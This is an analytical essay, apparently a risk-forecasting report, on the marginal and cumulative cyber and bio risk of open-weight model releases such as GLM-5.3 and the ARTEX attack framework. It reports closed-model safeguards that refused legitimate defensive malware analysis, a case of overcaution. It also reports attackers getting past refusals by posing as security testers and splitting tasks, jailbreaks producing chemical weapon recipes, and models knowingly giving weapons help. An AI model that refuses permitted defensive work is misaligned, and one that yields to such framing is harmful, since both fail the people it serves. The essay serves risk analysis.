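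OpenAI had to make this sort of comparison for its own model in August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reasoned that testing the model as released would miss what a determined attacker could turn it into. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further. They then trained gpt-oss as that attacker would, to be as capable as possible at hacking and at biology relevant to weapons.

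Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight rivals, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. For hacking they compared it only with o3, which it never beat. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. They also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75 percent of them. That might be practical for someone searching public code in private, but it would attract attention on a live system. In biology, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on OpenAI's other tests. On most of those tests, at least one open-weight rival already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. OpenAI judged the added risk small, which contributed to its decision to release the model.

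OpenAI retrained only its own model for the study. The rivals would presumably have improved with the same treatment, so the real gap between them and gpt-oss was probably smaller than the measured one. But Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. The judgement was reasonable for August 2025, though OpenAI was judging its own product.

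Meta made a weaker comparison for Code World Model, a much smaller open-weight model for programming. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assumes a malicious user who is not an expert in language models, so Meta did no harmful retraining. The model solved 10 of 40 hacking puzzles, while three other open models, including gpt-oss, solved 7, 10 and 11. Meta concluded that it added no serious risk "beyond those present in the current AI ecosystem" and published the weights.

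### How small additions become large

Wallace and colleagues warned developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open-weight releases could raise capabilities to dangerous levels without a clear jump in any single release.

Suppose a certain kind of attack succeeds 5 percent of the time with the best open-weight model. Five developers then release models in turn under the same rule, which allows any release that raises the success rate by less than 5 percentage points over the best model already available.

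| Release | Success rate before | Success rate after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 9% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Second | 9% | 13% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Third | 13% | 17% | 4 points | 12 points |
| Fourth | 17% | 21% | 4 points | 16 points |
| Fifth | 21% | 25% | 4 points | 20 points |

Every developer obeyed the rule, but the attack now succeeds five times as often, so 1,000 attempts a year lead to 250 break-ins instead of 50.

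Ordinary testing could easily miss steps this small. If each developer ran about 280 independent attempts per model, the standard error of the difference between two models would be about 3 points. A gain of 4 points would then be hard to tell from chance, and all five developers could honestly report that their model was no better than the last one. Comparing the fifth model with the original would clearly show the total gain of 20 points.

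Asking afterwards which release was responsible doesn't help. Once all five models are public, deleting any one of the first four would change nothing, because attackers would use the fifth. Deleting the fifth would lower the success rate from 25 to 21 percent. These effects sum to 4 points, although the five releases together added 20.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how the baseline moves. It compares a new model, Beam, with 12 open models and rates Beam's effect as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. The 12 include Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and gpt-oss, which OpenAI had judged in 2025 to add little. So a developer can now match the model that Anthropic described as dangerous in September and still correctly find that its own model adds almost nothing. In August 2025, no model in OpenAI's study could get through a simulated network without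 hints. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 took over a 20-machine network in one of ten attempts. The networks were different, so the two results don't measure the size of the change, but it was plainly large.

A simple remedy is to measure from a fixed date as well as from the latest release. If the developers in the example had also agreed not to go more than 10 points above the original 5 percent, the third release would have broken that limit.

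A fixed baseline overstates what a developer can prevent by holding back alone. If the third developer holds back and a rival publishes an equal model three months later, holding back delays the added break-ins by three months. In the example, each release adds 40 break-ins a year, so the delay prevents about 10. The estimate should therefore include how soon an equal model would have appeared anyway. But every developer can use this argument to justify a release, and if they all do, the success rate still reaches 25 percent. To prevent that, an agreed limit would have to bind most of the companies able to publish such a model, in China as well as the United States.

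Tse and colleagues propose setting lower warning levels for open-weight models than for closed ones, so that developers act sooner, because a closed developer can still reduce some of the risk after release by adding filters or withdrawing the model. Lower levels would limit how much each release could add to what people can already do, but they would not stop those additions from accumulating over successive releases.

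### What defenders gain

Defenders can use a released model too, and the added harm in the formula falls if they use it to lower attackers' success rates. The best evidence comes from July, when Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable had stopped investigators from taking apart the attackers' code because they misclassified the work as an attempt to build an exploit.

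How much a release helps defenders, like how much it helps attackers, depends on what they could already do. Hugging Face's alternative to GLM-5.2 was a closed model with the filters that ordinary customers get. If Anthropic or OpenAI had already approved Hugging Face as a trusted defender and relaxed those filters, GLM-5.2 might have added little. Companies that run closed models can therefore reduce the benefit of open-weight ones by quickly giving more defenders this kind of access. Until they do, open-weight models help defenders, especially small organisations that nobody has vetted. Defenders can also run an open-weight model on their own machines, which keeps evidence of a break-in away from outside companies.

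In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They also claimed that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards. CBS News reports that Amodei disputed this within days, saying it was "at least as likely" that they make it harder. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

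Papadatos's argument is stronger for hospitals, because a defender benefits only after finding the flaw, fixing it and installing the fix everywhere. But when software updates itself, one good fix protects everyone who uses it, which favors Delangue's argument. The same release could therefore make browsers safer and old hospital servers less safe.

### Z.ai's two weeks and its licence

Z.ai could not publish the weights and also match a closed developer's safeguards, but it took some precautions. Axios reported that Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments during the two-week delay. Z.ai also offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects' code for flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* observed that Z.ai's restrictions were temporary, while OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using their models that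 are best at exploits.

The 14-day delay was too short for much repair work. Z.ai said its models and security teams had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that only 53 were public at the announcement, with the rest under embargo while Z.ai notified the projects. Some projects may have fixed their flaws quietly, but fixing all the embargoed flaws before the release would have meant about 170 fixes a day. Even Firefox fixes took a median of 19 days to reach users. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 at the end of August could probably have found many of the same flaws.

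Two weeks was also too short for government testers. CAISI published its assessment 34 days after the announcement, when the weights had been public for about three weeks. Vetted partners could have told Z.ai sooner that the model was too dangerous to publish, and the delay would have been very valuable if Z.ai had been willing to cancel the release. But Z.ai had announced the timetable before the tests were finished.

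The two weeks also gave Z.ai time to improve the screening and monitoring on its own service. This was worthwhile because some attackers will use whatever is easiest, but it did not affect downloaded copies. In the five-release example, where each release adds 40 break-ins a year, a two-week delay with no other effect would prevent one or two break-ins.

Z.ai had a good reason to wait longer. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse that decision. Z.ai was already selling access to GLM-5.3 and could have continued while the embargoed flaws were fixed, and the scanning offer would have kept helping open-source projects. Waiting would have disadvantaged security teams that needed to run the model on their own machines. Z.ai had such teams in mind when it argued that advanced defensive tools should not be reserved for a few users of closed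 models.

The licence adds little protection. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, but GLM-5.3 has its own. Its new condition, quoted by Brand and Lambert (2026) in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, requires some companies to pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. It applies to companies that sell access to hosted models and whose revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeds $10 billion over any 12 months. Z.ai decides what the review covers, and the English text doesn't define "affiliates". The Chinese site ifeng reported in *GLM-5.3* that Li Zixuan of Z.ai confirmed the limit when the weights came out. Companies that build the model into their own products are exempt, as are those that only pass requests on to another host. GLM-5.3-Flash, the most downloaded version, is under the ordinary MIT licence, which has no such condition.

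The review could lead the biggest cloud companies to add filters, which would help if many people used GLM-5.3 through them. But those companies already know who their customers are and have reputations to protect. A criminal running a private copy will ignore the licence, and attackers who lack the hardware are more likely to look for a small host that doesn't vet its customers. The review would do more good if it covered small hosts too, although Z.ai would then have to inspect hundreds of companies and sue the ones that refused.

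## Looking for harm after a release

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August 2026, and in October there was a wave of cyberattacks and emergency software fixes. The timing doesn't show that the model contributed. Attacks were already rising, criminals were already using closed models, and defenders were using AI to find flaws. An observation is evidence that the release did harm only if we would be more likely to see it if the release did harm than if it didn't.

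### Attacks traced to the model

The most direct evidence would be an investigator's finding that attackers used GLM-5.3 in a particular break-in. Such findings are easier to make about a closed model, because its provider keeps records. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious use of Claude Code that the company noticed in mid-September 2025. The attackers told Claude that it worked for a security firm and split the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic was highly confident that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group. It could see that they had targeted about thirty organisations and broken into a few, and it estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. It also saw failures, such as passwords that Claude had made up.

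No company has such records for a downloaded model, so investigators rely on the evidence attackers leave behind. In autumn 2026 some attackers left a lot of evidence, and many were using ARTEX, free software that connects to almost any language model and gives AI agents the tools to plan and carry out a break-in. A Chinese engineer published it for authorised security testing in July, though *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) gives the date as August. *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 machines whose ARTEX control pages were open to the internet.

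On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX that drew on installations controlled by attackers. Chinese models were the most common, and DeepSeek's Flash models were far ahead because they were cheap and capable and would help anyone who called the work a security test, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). The FBI also mentioned GLM, the family that includes GLM-5.3, but only as one of the models ARTEX can use. That wouldn't be enough to answer "yes" to the question of whether an agency will identify GLM-5.3 as a tool in at least three break-ins.

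The FBI's sample probably leans towards careless attackers and is unlikely to include someone who hides the control page and runs a private copy of GLM-5.3. Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) reports Microsoft's warning that ARTEX works with altered models that have no safeguards, so no single company's records show everything ARTEX's users do.

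Tracing an attack to an open-weight model still wouldn't show that publishing the weights helped the attacker. DeepSeek sells access to its models as well as publishing their weights, and an attacker who buys that access, or steals someone else's, doesn't need the published weights. Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX users stealing keys to AI services and using them to pay for the search for more keys.

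A trace also doesn't show that the attackers needed that model. CyberCartel, a gang that attacks financial institutions in Latin America, switched to another model whenever one refused a request, and used ready-made malicious code if the models kept refusing, according to Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*. Losing access to one model would not have hindered the gang much. A trace to GLM-5.3 would be strong evidence of added harm if the attackers had used the model for something older models couldn't do, such as building a new exploit for a well-defended browser.

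### Exploited flaws and losses

The number of newly disclosed flaws is a poor measure of harm because it also rises when defenders find more flaws to fix. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) cites an Epoch AI graph in which critical flaws reported by some of the biggest technology companies and open-source projects rose from a couple of dozen a month a few years ago to about 600. Much of the increase comes from defenders' work. For example, OpenAI used one model to find 948 potential problems in the Linux kernel and 81 new flaws in Firefox, according to Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*.

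The rise also began too early for GLM-5.3 to have caused it. Ullrich (2026), in *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026*, counted 622 flaws in the monthly update that Microsoft issued on 14 July, a month before Z.ai announced the model. By October the total was more than 1,400, and Anthropic's Claude apparently helped to find many of them. (The two totals may not be comparable, since Ullrich left out 427 flaws in the browser code that Microsoft shares with Google.)

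The number of flaws that attackers use is a better measure than the share of public flaws that they use. Suppose 1,000 flaws become public in a month and attackers use 50 of them. Defenders then adopt AI, 2,000 become public and attackers use 60. The share has fallen from 5 to 3 percent, but attackers are using 20 percent more flaws, and victims care about the number. The number could still rise without any help from a new model, because every published fix shows attackers where to look. It also leaves out break-ins that use no flaw. In early 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal used several commercial AI services to get into more than 600 FortiGate security devices in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) attributes the campaign's success to weak passwords and exposed management ports.

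Money lost is closer to what people care about, but a single theft can dominate a year's total. On 29 October thieves took about $6.3 billion in digital assets from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The next day, analysts quoted in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) said they had seen no sign of AI. But four days later, Binance's preliminary report, summarised in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), described a fake recruitment process that tricked an employee into downloading malicious code. From the employee's computer, the thieves used one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two engineers' machines.

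The theft is nevertheless weak evidence about open-weight models. Neither article names the model behind Binance's tool, and using a company's own AI against it doesn't require anyone to publish weights. The preparations began in June, according to Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026), more than two months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. The FBI blames North Korea, which denies it. North Korean hackers had already stolen $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, according to Yaffe-Bellany and Volz's *Cyber Heist*. The analytics firm Chainalysis saw automation in how the Binance thieves moved the money, but ordinary scripts can automate transfers.

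If the FBI includes the theft in its 2026 total, it would add $6.3 billion to the $27 billion expected from the existing trend. That one theft would be enough to push the total to about $33 billion, past the $31 billion threshold for question four. Anyone using losses as an indicator should therefore also look at the number of victims and at the total without the largest theft.

### Time from disclosure to attack

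If GLM-5.3 makes exploits easier to build, attackers should start using newly disclosed flaws sooner. This is a good indicator for the warning because Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn fixes that hadn't yet reached Firefox users into working exploits for about $1,000 each. But closed models and other software can also speed up attackers. In 2025, people on underground forums claimed to have used HexStrike, a tool that connects AI models to hacking programs, against flaws in Citrix products within hours of disclosure, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

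The interval can also seem to shrink when nothing has changed. Suppose attackers take 10, 60 and 300 days to start using three flaws disclosed on the same day. An analyst who looks after 90 days sees only the first two attacks and calculates an average of 35 days. After a year the average is 123. Recent flaws therefore seem to be attacked sooner, because the slow attacks haven't happened yet. An analyst can avoid this by comparing the share of flaws attacked within, say, 30 days of disclosure, and leaving out flaws that have been public for less than that.

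Publicity matters too. When newspapers and governments discuss a flaw, more people try to use it and more companies look for the attempts.

### Investigators' counts

The security company CrowdStrike saw about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October by the 29th, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). If the attacks were independent, chance would typically produce a difference of about √(45 + 126) ≈ 13, so the actual difference of 81 is far too large to be due to chance.

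The rise in detected attacks could still partly reflect a change in what investigators notice, since they learned in October what ARTEX looks like. Such tools "trade stealth for speed", according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that their heavy traffic makes them easier to detect. If a quiet human intruder switches to a noisy agent, the number of detected attacks goes up even if the number of break-ins doesn't. The centre expects this detection advantage to shrink as developers build stealthier tools, and the count could then fall while attacks increase.

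Investigators also count different things. CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese-linked group it calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. It thought about 140 of them had probably been breached, and it had confirmed further activity inside nine. A headline could use any of these three numbers.

Microsoft's account of Storm-0940, another group aligned with the Chinese state, has the same problem. After the group broke into the backup service of the software company ConnectWise, it used ARTEX to try to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems. A news site quoted Microsoft as saying that the group had used the tool "to reach" them. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) noted the difference. Microsoft said most of the targeting failed. A before-and-after comparison should count confirmed break-ins, or at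 least count the same category in both periods.

### The baseline from closed models

Criminals and spies would have used AI in autumn 2026 even if no Chinese company had ever published a model's weights. The espionage campaign of 2025 and the attacks on FortiGate devices used commercial services, and at least two large campaigns that autumn also used closed models.

| Campaign | When | Models | Reported result |
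|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored espionage | September 2025 | Claude | About 30 targets, a few breached |
| FortiGate devices | January to February 2026 | Several commercial services | More than 600 devices breached |
| South Korean financial institutions | September to October 2026 | Claude, through ARTEX | Data on about 67,000 people stolen |
| CyberCartel in Latin America | reported October 2026 | Claude, Grok and a Moonshot model | More than 400 institutions targeted |
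| Vapor Panda | October 2026 | Mostly DeepSeek | 9 breaches confirmed, about 140 probable |

The CyberCartel figure counts targets, and Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* cautions that not all of them were necessarily breached. The FBI's figure of 67,000 covers attacks with ARTEX on South Korean institutions, and CrowdStrike identified Claude in a campaign against those institutions.

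Safeguards on closed models did not stop these attacks, but they let the companies cut off the attackers afterwards. Anthropic blocked CyberCartel's access, and it banned the spies' accounts during a ten-day investigation in 2025. Investigators measuring the harm from open weights should therefore look for attacks that continued after a provider cut the attackers off, or for attackers who moved to a downloaded model after losing their accounts. The total number of attacks that involved AI counts those using open and closed models together.

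The table probably makes closed models look worse, relative to open ones, than they are. Their providers can find misuse in their own records and publish it, but when attackers run a private copy of an open model, others learn which model they used only if the attackers are careless.

### Comparing the months before and after

Investigators can compare the harm after a release with the trend before it. Suppose they record 100 break-ins with AI in June, 110 in July and 121 in August, an increase of 10 percent a month. If that trend continued without a release, they would expect about 161 in November. If they record 200, the excess is 39. Subtracting August's figure from November's would give 79, about twice as much.

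The trend can also change for other reasons. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale in June, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and a Chinese engineer published ARTEX in July, all less than three months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. A comparison group helps separate the effect of GLM-5.3 from these other causes. GLM-5.3 improved on earlier open-weight models most at building exploits, so its release should increase break-ins that use new exploits more than those that use guessed passwords. Suppose the first kind rises from 40 to 70 a month and the second from 100 to 150. If exploit break-ins had grown at the same rate as password break-ins, they would have risen by half, to 60, so the release might account for the other 10. However, closed models also got better at exploits in the same months, so even those 10 could have other causes.

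Under-reporting has little effect on this kind of comparison if the share of attacks reported stays constant. If investigators always hear about one attack in ten, a doubling of attacks still doubles the count. But if the reported share rises from 10 to 15 percent while 1,000 attacks happen each month, the monthly count rises by 50 percent, from 100 to 150, even though the number of attacks hasn't changed.

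Companies disclose misuse after a delay, which makes recent months look quieter than they were. Google's investigators had seen ARTEX in their cases since late August, but no company publicly linked it to a campaign until CrowdStrike did in early October. Anthropic took about two months to publish the espionage case it discovered in September 2025. A fair comparison therefore counts the cases publicly known for each month after the same length of time, so August's total at the end of November should be compared with November's total at the end of February.

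### Lambert's argument and Black October

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made the best-known case that the harm hadn't appeared. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level at which Anthropic had worried about Mythos, and that its weights had been public for over a month with little public evidence that much had changed. He also wrote that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". In his view, the people raising the alarm were in effect making a "falsifiable prediction" of unprecedented harm to computer infrastructure, and they were "set up to be wrong". The argument dates from 6 October, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article on the hosting company Donweb's blog. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes it at length.

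A series of flaws and attacks that security workers called Black October followed about two weeks later. Sundararajan's *Black October* lists the main events. On 17 October a researcher reported weak keys behind certificates that prove a website's identity. On 21 October the PHP Foundation announced two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, that let an outsider take over a server. GitLab, a service where programmers store code, fixed a flaw with the highest possible severity rating, and attackers compromised a version of LiteLLM, a popular tool for connecting to AI models. Microsoft described the ARTEX attacks on ConnectWise's customers the same week.

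The PHP flaws caused the most alarm. People had raised the possibility of such an attack as early as 2004, but nobody had made one work until researchers did so with AI in August 2026. They reported the problem privately, and the maintainers spent two months on a fix. The plan was to release the fix before announcing the flaws, but news of them leaked more than six hours early, according to *The Hackening* (thezvi, 2026). Amazon had already seen someone try to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the announcement. *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow* (Hindustan Times) reports that within days attackers were using them to break into systems in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Several European governments took websites offline.

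As far as the public accounts show, nobody found these flaws with an open-weight model. One team used OpenAI's models and the other used models from Google, which owns the security firm Wiz. The accounts don't identify any models that the attackers used. Much of Black October therefore consisted of defenders using closed models to find old flaws, followed by a leak and a rush to patch.

The PHP case also gives Lambert's argument some support. GLM-5.3 was free to download for about seven weeks while a large part of the web still had the flaws, and the first known attempt to use them came at the end of that time. Either few attackers were searching PHP with capable models, or their models couldn't find the flaws easily. One defender's team found them overnight by telling a frontier model little more than to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP, but the team had already heard that a PHP problem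 was coming.

On 30 October Lambert reconsidered the earlier argument in an essay that revisited what people had said in April, including the podcast host Rob Wiblin's view that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". Lambert still largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it", conceded that "fine" had been too vague, and gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe. Lambert also doubted that Binance was a good indicator, because thieves have been stealing from cryptocurrency firms for as long as the firms have existed.

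The revision was smaller than the title suggests, and it left a weakness in the original argument. GLM-5.3 arrived almost five months after Anthropic began giving Mythos to defenders, who used the time to find thousands of flaws. So a quiet September shows little about what would have happened if criminals had got the same ability in April, before any of the flaws were fixed.

Lambert was also rebutting a stronger claim than some of the warnings made. The early October essay predicted that an open Mythos would look "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk", and in August Brockman had also predicted an acceleration, so both could be right. Lambert's criticism is much stronger against people who expected infrastructure to collapse than against Brockman, whose sentence was too vague for a few quiet weeks to refute.

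#### What emerged afterwards

In November, evidence grew of harm from AI and of attackers using Chinese models. Microsoft named six groups that had adopted ARTEX, including two from North Korea. By then the analysis company Infrawatch had found more than 130 variants of the software, and the number of servers running it had risen sharply, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026). In early December the FBI warned that attackers had been automating several stages of break-ins at government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure targets since at least October. LB.ua's *ФБР попередило що хакери використовують штучний інтелект для автоматизації атак у США* (2026) links the warning to breaches of an unclassified CIA system, an FBI criminal database and systems at the Department of Agriculture. Officials increasingly suspected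 Chinese-linked hackers using ARTEX, but the agencies had not confirmed this.

Vapor Panda is the clearest case of misuse involving a model whose developer publishes weights. The group's ARTEX installation ran mostly on DeepSeek, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). CrowdStrike recovered the group's transcripts but couldn't identify a second, commercial model that the group used. It is unclear from the article whether the group ran DeepSeek on its own machines or paid for the service.

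None of these investigations ties an attack to GLM-5.3, and the methods they describe are mostly old. ARTEX guesses weak passwords, exploits website flaws and reads keys that people have left in files, and Microsoft found no new techniques in it. Vapor Panda got into a Greek government body using keys that were in a 2022 file and that nobody seemed to have changed since. The group's advantage was speed, with CrowdStrike seeing more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 from a person at a keyboard.

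The tests in August and September didn't measure this route to harm. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero in Anthropic's exploit-building tests, yet the FBI found that the attackers favoured the Flash family. A cheap model that can't write a browser exploit can still try thousands of stolen passwords and follow up the ones that work. Someone who judged the danger only by ExploitBench would have worried about the wrong model. The autumn's evidence therefore supports a general warning that cheap models help attackers reach more victims. It gives much less support to the claim that GLM-5.3's improvement at exploits was decisive.

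Some public claims went beyond the evidence. On 12 November the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Iran had used a Chinese model in an attack that shut down refrigeration in French supermarkets. He offered no evidence, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026). As of October, there had been no public confirmation that the attackers used AI at all, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*. Researchers at the security company Claroty showed that AI could help build working exploits against the same refrigeration systems in 28 minutes for about $6. That makes Bessent's claim possible, but the attackers could just as well have used a closed model.

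### What OpenAI found after GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, and held back the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing. It published a version with 124 million parameters first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Releasing the model in stages gave OpenAI time to watch for misuse before it published each larger version. That November it reported that it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no strong evidence of misuse.

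Criminals could already write spam cheaply, so the model probably wasn't useful enough for them to misuse. OpenAI's caution is a poor explanation for the lack of misuse, because two computer scientists published their own copy of the full-sized model in August 2019, three months before OpenAI did.

But OpenAI could easily have missed some misuse. Its detector recognised about 95 percent of the full model's output. Suppose a similar detector also wrongly flags 5 percent of human writing, and one message in 1,000 comes from GPT-2. Among 1,000 messages, it would flag about 50 written by people and one by GPT-2, so an investigator would have to check about 51 messages to find the one from the model. Finding "no strong evidence" in such a search is compatible with a fair amount of low-grade misuse, but not with misuse on a very large scale.

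The review also covered only one model, GPT-2, over nine months. It was good evidence that the specific fear about that model had not come true by then, but weak evidence about later language models, which criminals did find useful for phishing.

### How far a quiet period should move a forecast

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. It measures how far the observation should change someone's mind. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that GLM-5.3's release raised cyber harm. They think that there is a 50 percent chance of seeing no rise by a certain date if the claim is true, because of delays and missed attacks, and a 90 percent chance if it is false. The date arrives and there is no visible rise. The probability that the claim is true is then

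(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25 / 0.70 ≈ 0.36

The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, so the quiet period lowers the forecaster's estimate from 50 to 36 percent, which is a real change but far from a refutation.

The 50 percent is the important input, and the forecaster can work it out from how attacks become public. Suppose the release led to 20 serious break-ins in the first five weeks, and each had a 2 percent chance of becoming public in that time with GLM-5.3 identified. The chance that the public would hear of none is 0.98²⁰, or 67 percent, so hearing of none is almost no evidence that the break-ins didn't happen. If each had a 10 percent chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing of none would be 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent, and hearing of none would be strong evidence.

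Lambert's essay of 6 October appeared 39 days after the weights came out, so the low figure is more realistic for it. Attackers needed time to set up the model, investigators needed time to notice, and few investigators could have named the model. Suppose the chance of seeing no public evidence of harm was 90 percent if the claim was true and 98 percent if it was false. Seeing none would then lower the probability of the claim only from 50 to 48 percent. Lambert was right that there was no public evidence of harm, but it was too early for that to mean much. The lack of public evidence about GLM-5.3 in early December means more, because investigators have by now published transcripts and lists of models from many attacks.

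A visible rise needs the same treatment. In the first example, the chance of a rise was 50 percent if the claim was true and 10 percent if it was false, so seeing one would have raised the probability of the claim from 50 to 83 percent. But 10 percent is too low for a season in which ARTEX was spreading and closed models were improving. If the chances are instead 70 percent and 40 percent, seeing a rise raises the probability only from 50 to 64 percent.

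The reports on ARTEX from the FBI, Microsoft and CrowdStrike should count as little more than one observation, because they describe many of the same attacks with the same tool. A forecaster who applied that update three times, once for each report, would mistakenly reach 84 percent.

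## Judging forecasts of biological and chemical misuse

Criminals break into computers every day, so investigators can compare the number of break-ins before and after GLM-5.3's release. They can't use this method to check a warning that a rival's model will help people make biological weapons, because biological attacks have been very rare, as Righetti (2025) notes in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a study for the research organisation GovAI. However, an attack that started an epidemic could kill millions.

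Suppose a release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 0.3 percent to 1.5 percent. The chance of five years without an attack is then 0.985⁵, or about 93 percent, compared with 0.997⁵, or 98.5 percent, without the release. Five years without an attack are therefore almost as likely if the warning is right as if it is wrong. A forecaster who was 50 percent confident that the release raised the risk should still be 48.5 percent confident after those five years. Lowering that confidence to 20 percent would take about 114 years without an attack.

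An attack would be much stronger evidence. It is five times as likely in any year if the release raised the risk, so it would move the forecaster's confidence that the release did so from 50 to 83 percent. But that evidence would come too late to help prevent the attack. If an attack killed 100,000 people, the extra 1.2 percentage points of annual risk would amount to 1,200 expected deaths a year, even though most years would pass without one.

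Chemical weapons don't spread from person to person, so a single chemical attack would probably kill fewer people than an epidemic. Much of the research on AI and weapons concerns biology, and forecasters have to rely on indirect evidence for both biological and chemical misuse.

### Tests of what models know

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to fix failed experiments. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Until then, developers could use such tests to rule out danger, since a model that knew less than experts was unlikely to teach a beginner much. METR argues that the tests can no longer do this alone. Anthropic made a similar admission about its model Opus 4.6 in February 2026, saying that clearly ruling out the next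 level of danger "may soon be difficult or impossible" (quoted in Zhang).

A high score measures a model's answers, not what a person manages to do with them, so it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. It is also weak evidence about any one release if rival models already score as high, as OpenAI found when it studied gpt-oss.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models. This finding is mainly about safeguards, because CAISI ran the American models with the filters the public gets and ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights with only its trained refusals. That is a fair comparison of what an ordinary user would encounter. CAISI calls the result a lower bound on what a determined user could get from GLM-5.2.

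CAISI also tested the models on graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent, Opus 4.8 90.9 percent and GPT-5.5 95.5 percent. GLM-5.2 therefore isn't far behind in textbook knowledge, though these questions are weak evidence about laboratory work.

Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help with chemical weapons when they were operating a computer. CBS News reports that the security firm Mindgard spent a week jailbreaking Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and got it to produce recipes for chemical weapons. Both findings show that models sometimes answer when they should refuse, but not whether a reader could follow the answers successfully.

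### Trials with beginners

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a large uplift trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety filters.

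The participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. Three of the five tasks represented the main stages of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

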